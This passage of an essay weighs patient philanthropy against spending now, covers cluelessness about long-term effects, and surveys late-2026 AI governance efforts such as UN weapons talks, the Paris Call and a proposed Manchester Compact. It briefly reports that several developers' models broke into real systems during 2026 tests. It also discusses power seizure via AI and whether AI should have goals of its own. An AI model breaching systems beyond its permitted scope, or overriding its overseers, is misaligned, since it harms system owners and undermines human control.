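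MacAskill relies on a model from the economist Philip Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). In its basic form, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the benefit of extra spending diminishes, and how good the opportunities are at that time. The last factor is what MacAskill calls influentialness. A patient donor saves while their money grows faster than opportunities get worse, and spends heavily when an exceptional opportunity arrives.

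In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell explained why donors can usually do more good by investing and giving later. In his example, investments return 6% a year, while the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises by 4% a year. Returns are higher because most people would rather have things sooner and demand extra interest for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can collect that extra interest. Land prices reflect the same impatience. Trammell said that the right to use a piece of land for the next hundred years costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so the right to use it forever after that costs only about 10%.

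The gain from investing money to give later is much smaller than the growth of the fund. On Trammell's figures, the money grows about 115,000-fold in 200 years, but the cost of doing good rises about 2,550-fold, so the fund does 45 times as much good as giving now. A small yearly chance of losing the fund can cancel that gain.

| Chance of losing the fund each year | Chance it lasts 200 years | Expected good compared with giving now |
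|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45 times |
| 0.5% | 37% | 17 times |
| 1% | 13% | 6 times |
| 2% | 2% | 0.8 times |

A donor can lose a fund because a government seizes it or because its trustees come to want something else. After a quick look at foundations and other institutions meant to last, Trammell tentatively put the combined rate of such losses at 0.5% a year. Some medieval religious orders took vows of poverty and had palaces 200 years later. Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs came to own well over a tenth of some Middle Eastern economies, as he remembered the figures, but were eventually lost to expropriation or the First World War. Governments may be more tempted to seize larger funds, in which case 0.5% is too low for the large fund that patient investing is meant to produce.

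Trustees can also follow a founder's stated purpose too closely. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, is about 400 years old, and Trammell points out that nobody can be sure whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or just saw their poverty as an urgent problem at the time.

Human extinction would make the savings worthless too. A 1% annual chance of extinction that nobody could reduce would affect the calculation much as the same chance of confiscation does. But if money spent now could reduce the risk, the donor would have a strong reason not to wait, because a fund saved until 2226 could not prevent an extinction in 2040.

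*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* raises a different objection. A donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today, who could invest it themselves. At 7% a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they spent it on food or a new roof instead, that would suggest they had better uses for it than saving. Trammell thinks people give too little weight to their descendants, so he would not accept their choice as proof. But a donor who overrides that choice withholds money from poor people today to benefit later people who will probably be richer.

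Patient giving has attracted little money so far. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give to charity, started the fund with $1 million. If the fund lasts two centuries and grows at 5% a year, that would become about $17 billion.

By Trammell's reasoning, a hinge as long as Parfit's would not by itself justify spending now. If the next 400 years all offered equally good opportunities, Trammell would still save now and spend near the end of the period, when the fund was far larger. Spending now makes sense only if this year or this decade offers much better opportunities than later ones. He told Wiblin and colleagues that AI could be a reason to think so. If transformative AI were coming soon, it might end in catastrophe or make everyone so rich that gifts no longer mattered, and in either case the chance to help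 would be brief. He added that AI might also raise investment returns and help institutions stay true to their founders' aims, but on balance he thought people who expected it within about a decade should spend. Many more people expect that now than did in 2020, and under his model they have reason to spend now rather than save.

### Does changing minds count as spending?

The comparison depends on a distinction between spending and investing that Mogensen thinks MacAskill never draws clearly. Earlier people influence later ones and never the reverse, so the claim that influence has been rising is surprising. MacAskill can make it only because he excludes whatever people achieve by investing. If someone in 1600 did good by improving what we can do today, MacAskill can call that investment and not count it toward the influence people had in 1600.

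Suppose a donor spends $1 million today persuading people to care about future generations, and convinces a thousand of them. If they save their money and eventually give $3 million to the donor's cause, the campaign has worked like an investment that tripled. If they vote for a government that regulates AI more carefully, the campaign looks more like direct spending. Most might do a little of both, and the donor can't know the proportions in advance.

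MacAskill's definition could classify the campaign as either investment or spending. He counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, people who care equally about everyone's welfare, as investment. But he also says that people in 1600 had poor opportunities, except perhaps to shape the values of the time, which suggests that changing values is spending. The campaign's results count towards the influence of people today only if it is spending, even though the donor does the same thing in either case.

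Mogensen points out that if anything whose main benefits come far in the future counted as an investment, then everything longtermists do would be investment, including work to prevent extinction next year. They would then have no choice to make between spending and investing.

He also shows that influence can rise without giving anyone a reason to save. If a dollar spent directly did one unit of good in 1926 and does ten in 2026, influence by MacAskill's measure has risen tenfold. But if investing a dollar had the same expected value as spending it in both years, saving was no better than spending in either. Donors need to compare what spending and saving would achieve from today, and they can't do that from the trend in only one of them.

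This weakens the inductive argument more than it weakens the case for patient giving. Trammell can compare a particular campaign with a particular investment fund without deciding what to call either. He already counts some fundraising and recruitment as investment, if the recruits go on to invest or recruit others. However, the comparison has to start from what people could achieve now, and the poor record of donors in 1600 is weak evidence of that.

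### Which choices cannot wait?

By 2025 MacAskill was arguing that some opportunities will disappear long before people learn much more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse also accept that people can leave some problems to an aligned superintelligence. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today achieves little beyond helping patients in the meantime. Molecular manufacturing and technology for altering people's preferences will probably arrive late, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for them now, though they would like a few people to become experts.

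Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. A politician or company chief might use moderately capable AI to seize power. This is probably easier than a takeover by AI alone, because the person already has money, staff and perhaps soldiers. Others could not then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new ruler would control it.

Some precedents are also hard to change once governments have set them. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had remained effectively unchanged for almost 60 years.

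Institutions take time to build, and superintelligent advice might not make negotiators agree much faster. Leaders usually hold office for several years, so voters and company boards may choose the leaders in charge during an intelligence explosion well before it begins. Those leaders will also have to rely partly on what they already know, because they may have no time to learn the background once it starts.

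Rival powers can agree to share the benefits of AI only while none of them knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of being first to superintelligence and taking control of all the world's resources. It might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of those resources, since it would get enormous wealth without the risk of ending up with nothing. But the winner might be strong enough to ignore the treaty, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

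AI researchers' bargaining power is also temporary. Companies need them, so they could refuse to work for any company that crossed certain limits. They will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs. That may happen soon, because OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks without help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people needn't be certain of an intelligence explosion to prepare for one, just as homeowners have to buy insurance before a fire starts. Many of their recommendations, such as letting civil servants use advanced AI or training some experts in space law, would cost little if the explosion never came. The insurance comparison works less well for slowing AI down, because that could delay cures for people who are ill now.

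This case for acting now fits the inductive argument better than it first seems to, because if later people will know more, one of the most useful things to do today is to preserve their choices. For example, governments could postpone deciding who owns the stars by agreeing that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the solar system without broad international approval.

MacAskill describes a similar aim in an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state from which people can work out what a good future would be and move towards it. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. But people have to decide who takes part and how, and a bad process could be as hard to change as a bad answer.

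### Can anyone tell which actions help?

Nearly everything people do has effects they can't foresee. If you stop to give a stranger directions, you may change when that person gets home, which children they have, and whether one of their descendants becomes a tyrant. Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that this kind of ignorance is harmless. You have no more reason to think that stopping will produce a tyrant than that it will prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value.

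She is more troubled by cases of what she calls *complex cluelessness*, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. AI safety research can be an example. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably should prevent some accidents, but it also makes AI more useful, which brings in money to build more powerful systems. Suppose the method lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points through greater safety and raises it by 0.05 to 0.2 points through faster development. The net effect could then be anything from a reduction of 0.05 points to an increase of 0.1, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

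One reply is that you should make your best estimate of every effect, add them up and choose the action with the highest total. Greaves accepts that this may be right in the end. The method always produces an answer, but when the evidence is this thin, a slightly different guess can change whether a project is judged good or harmful.

Recommendations about AI conflict in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to slow down an intelligence explosion, perhaps through mandatory safety tests. But they also suggest speeding up the discovery of better algorithms now. This would start the explosion sooner but leave fewer improvements for AI to find later, so the peak rate of change might be lower. Either policy could be right, but a donor who funded the wrong one would make the problem worse.

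The character of AI systems raises another such question. In the February interview, published by 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says that AI should have some concern for others and should not simply obey. He acknowledges that a system with no goals of its own might be safer, since it would have no reason to seek power. But it might pick up goals by accident, because it learned from the writing of people who had them. MacAskill isn't sure which is safer, but he thinks experiments could help settle it. This question is therefore much easier to answer than how a choice will affect the next million years.

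Cluelessness varies from one action to another. People can check within months whether an emergency shutdown works, and they can be fairly confident that monitoring wastewater for new viruses will do more good than harm. They have far less reason to be confident about whether the world would go better in the long run if one country led in AI or several did. A longtermist can still prefer work on shutdowns and virus monitoring, though it may not be what matters most.

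Saving money for later people to use also has uncertain effects. A donor who leaves money to people in 2226 doesn't know what they will value or what they will do with it. Waiting helps only if those people are better at predicting distant effects, and they may not be, even if they know more science.

Early rules for a new technology can miss their target. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This reasonably identified the most capable models of the time. But developers have since improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which a count of training calculations doesn't capture. Regulators can revise a threshold like this fairly easily, but a treaty would be much harder to correct if every major power had to agree again.

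### Three attempts in November 2026

Governments took up several of these questions in November 2026, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write them, and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

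Armies are moving ahead before the text is finished. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants its new command for drones to begin operating by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline. AI will also change while the experts write. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. The talks show that diplomats can still influence how armies use AI, but by the time the talks end, diplomats may be trying to change forces that already exist.

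Governments and companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security faster because it required less of them and left out those who might have refused. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

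The shared alerts could be useful. Several developers' models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, and a quick warning from one company could help the others check their own test environments. But Google and Meta, whose models were also involved in such incidents, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Companies that signed can still decide that outside testing isn't appropriate.

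Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could reach governments that the Paris Call did not.

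A promise of human control is also the step that best fits the argument that opportunities to shape the outcome are closing. Governments may find it easier to make that promise in 2027, while none of them has a superintelligence, than after one of them does. But the promise means little until they define control. Without a definition, a government might keep its promise by having a person approve thousands of an AI system's decisions a day without understanding them.

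Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Parliament could pass a law without other countries' consent, and it would bind companies that operate in Britain. An agreement that included the United States and China would do far more to control the most powerful systems, but it would not be reached until 2040 if it took as long as the weapons talks have.
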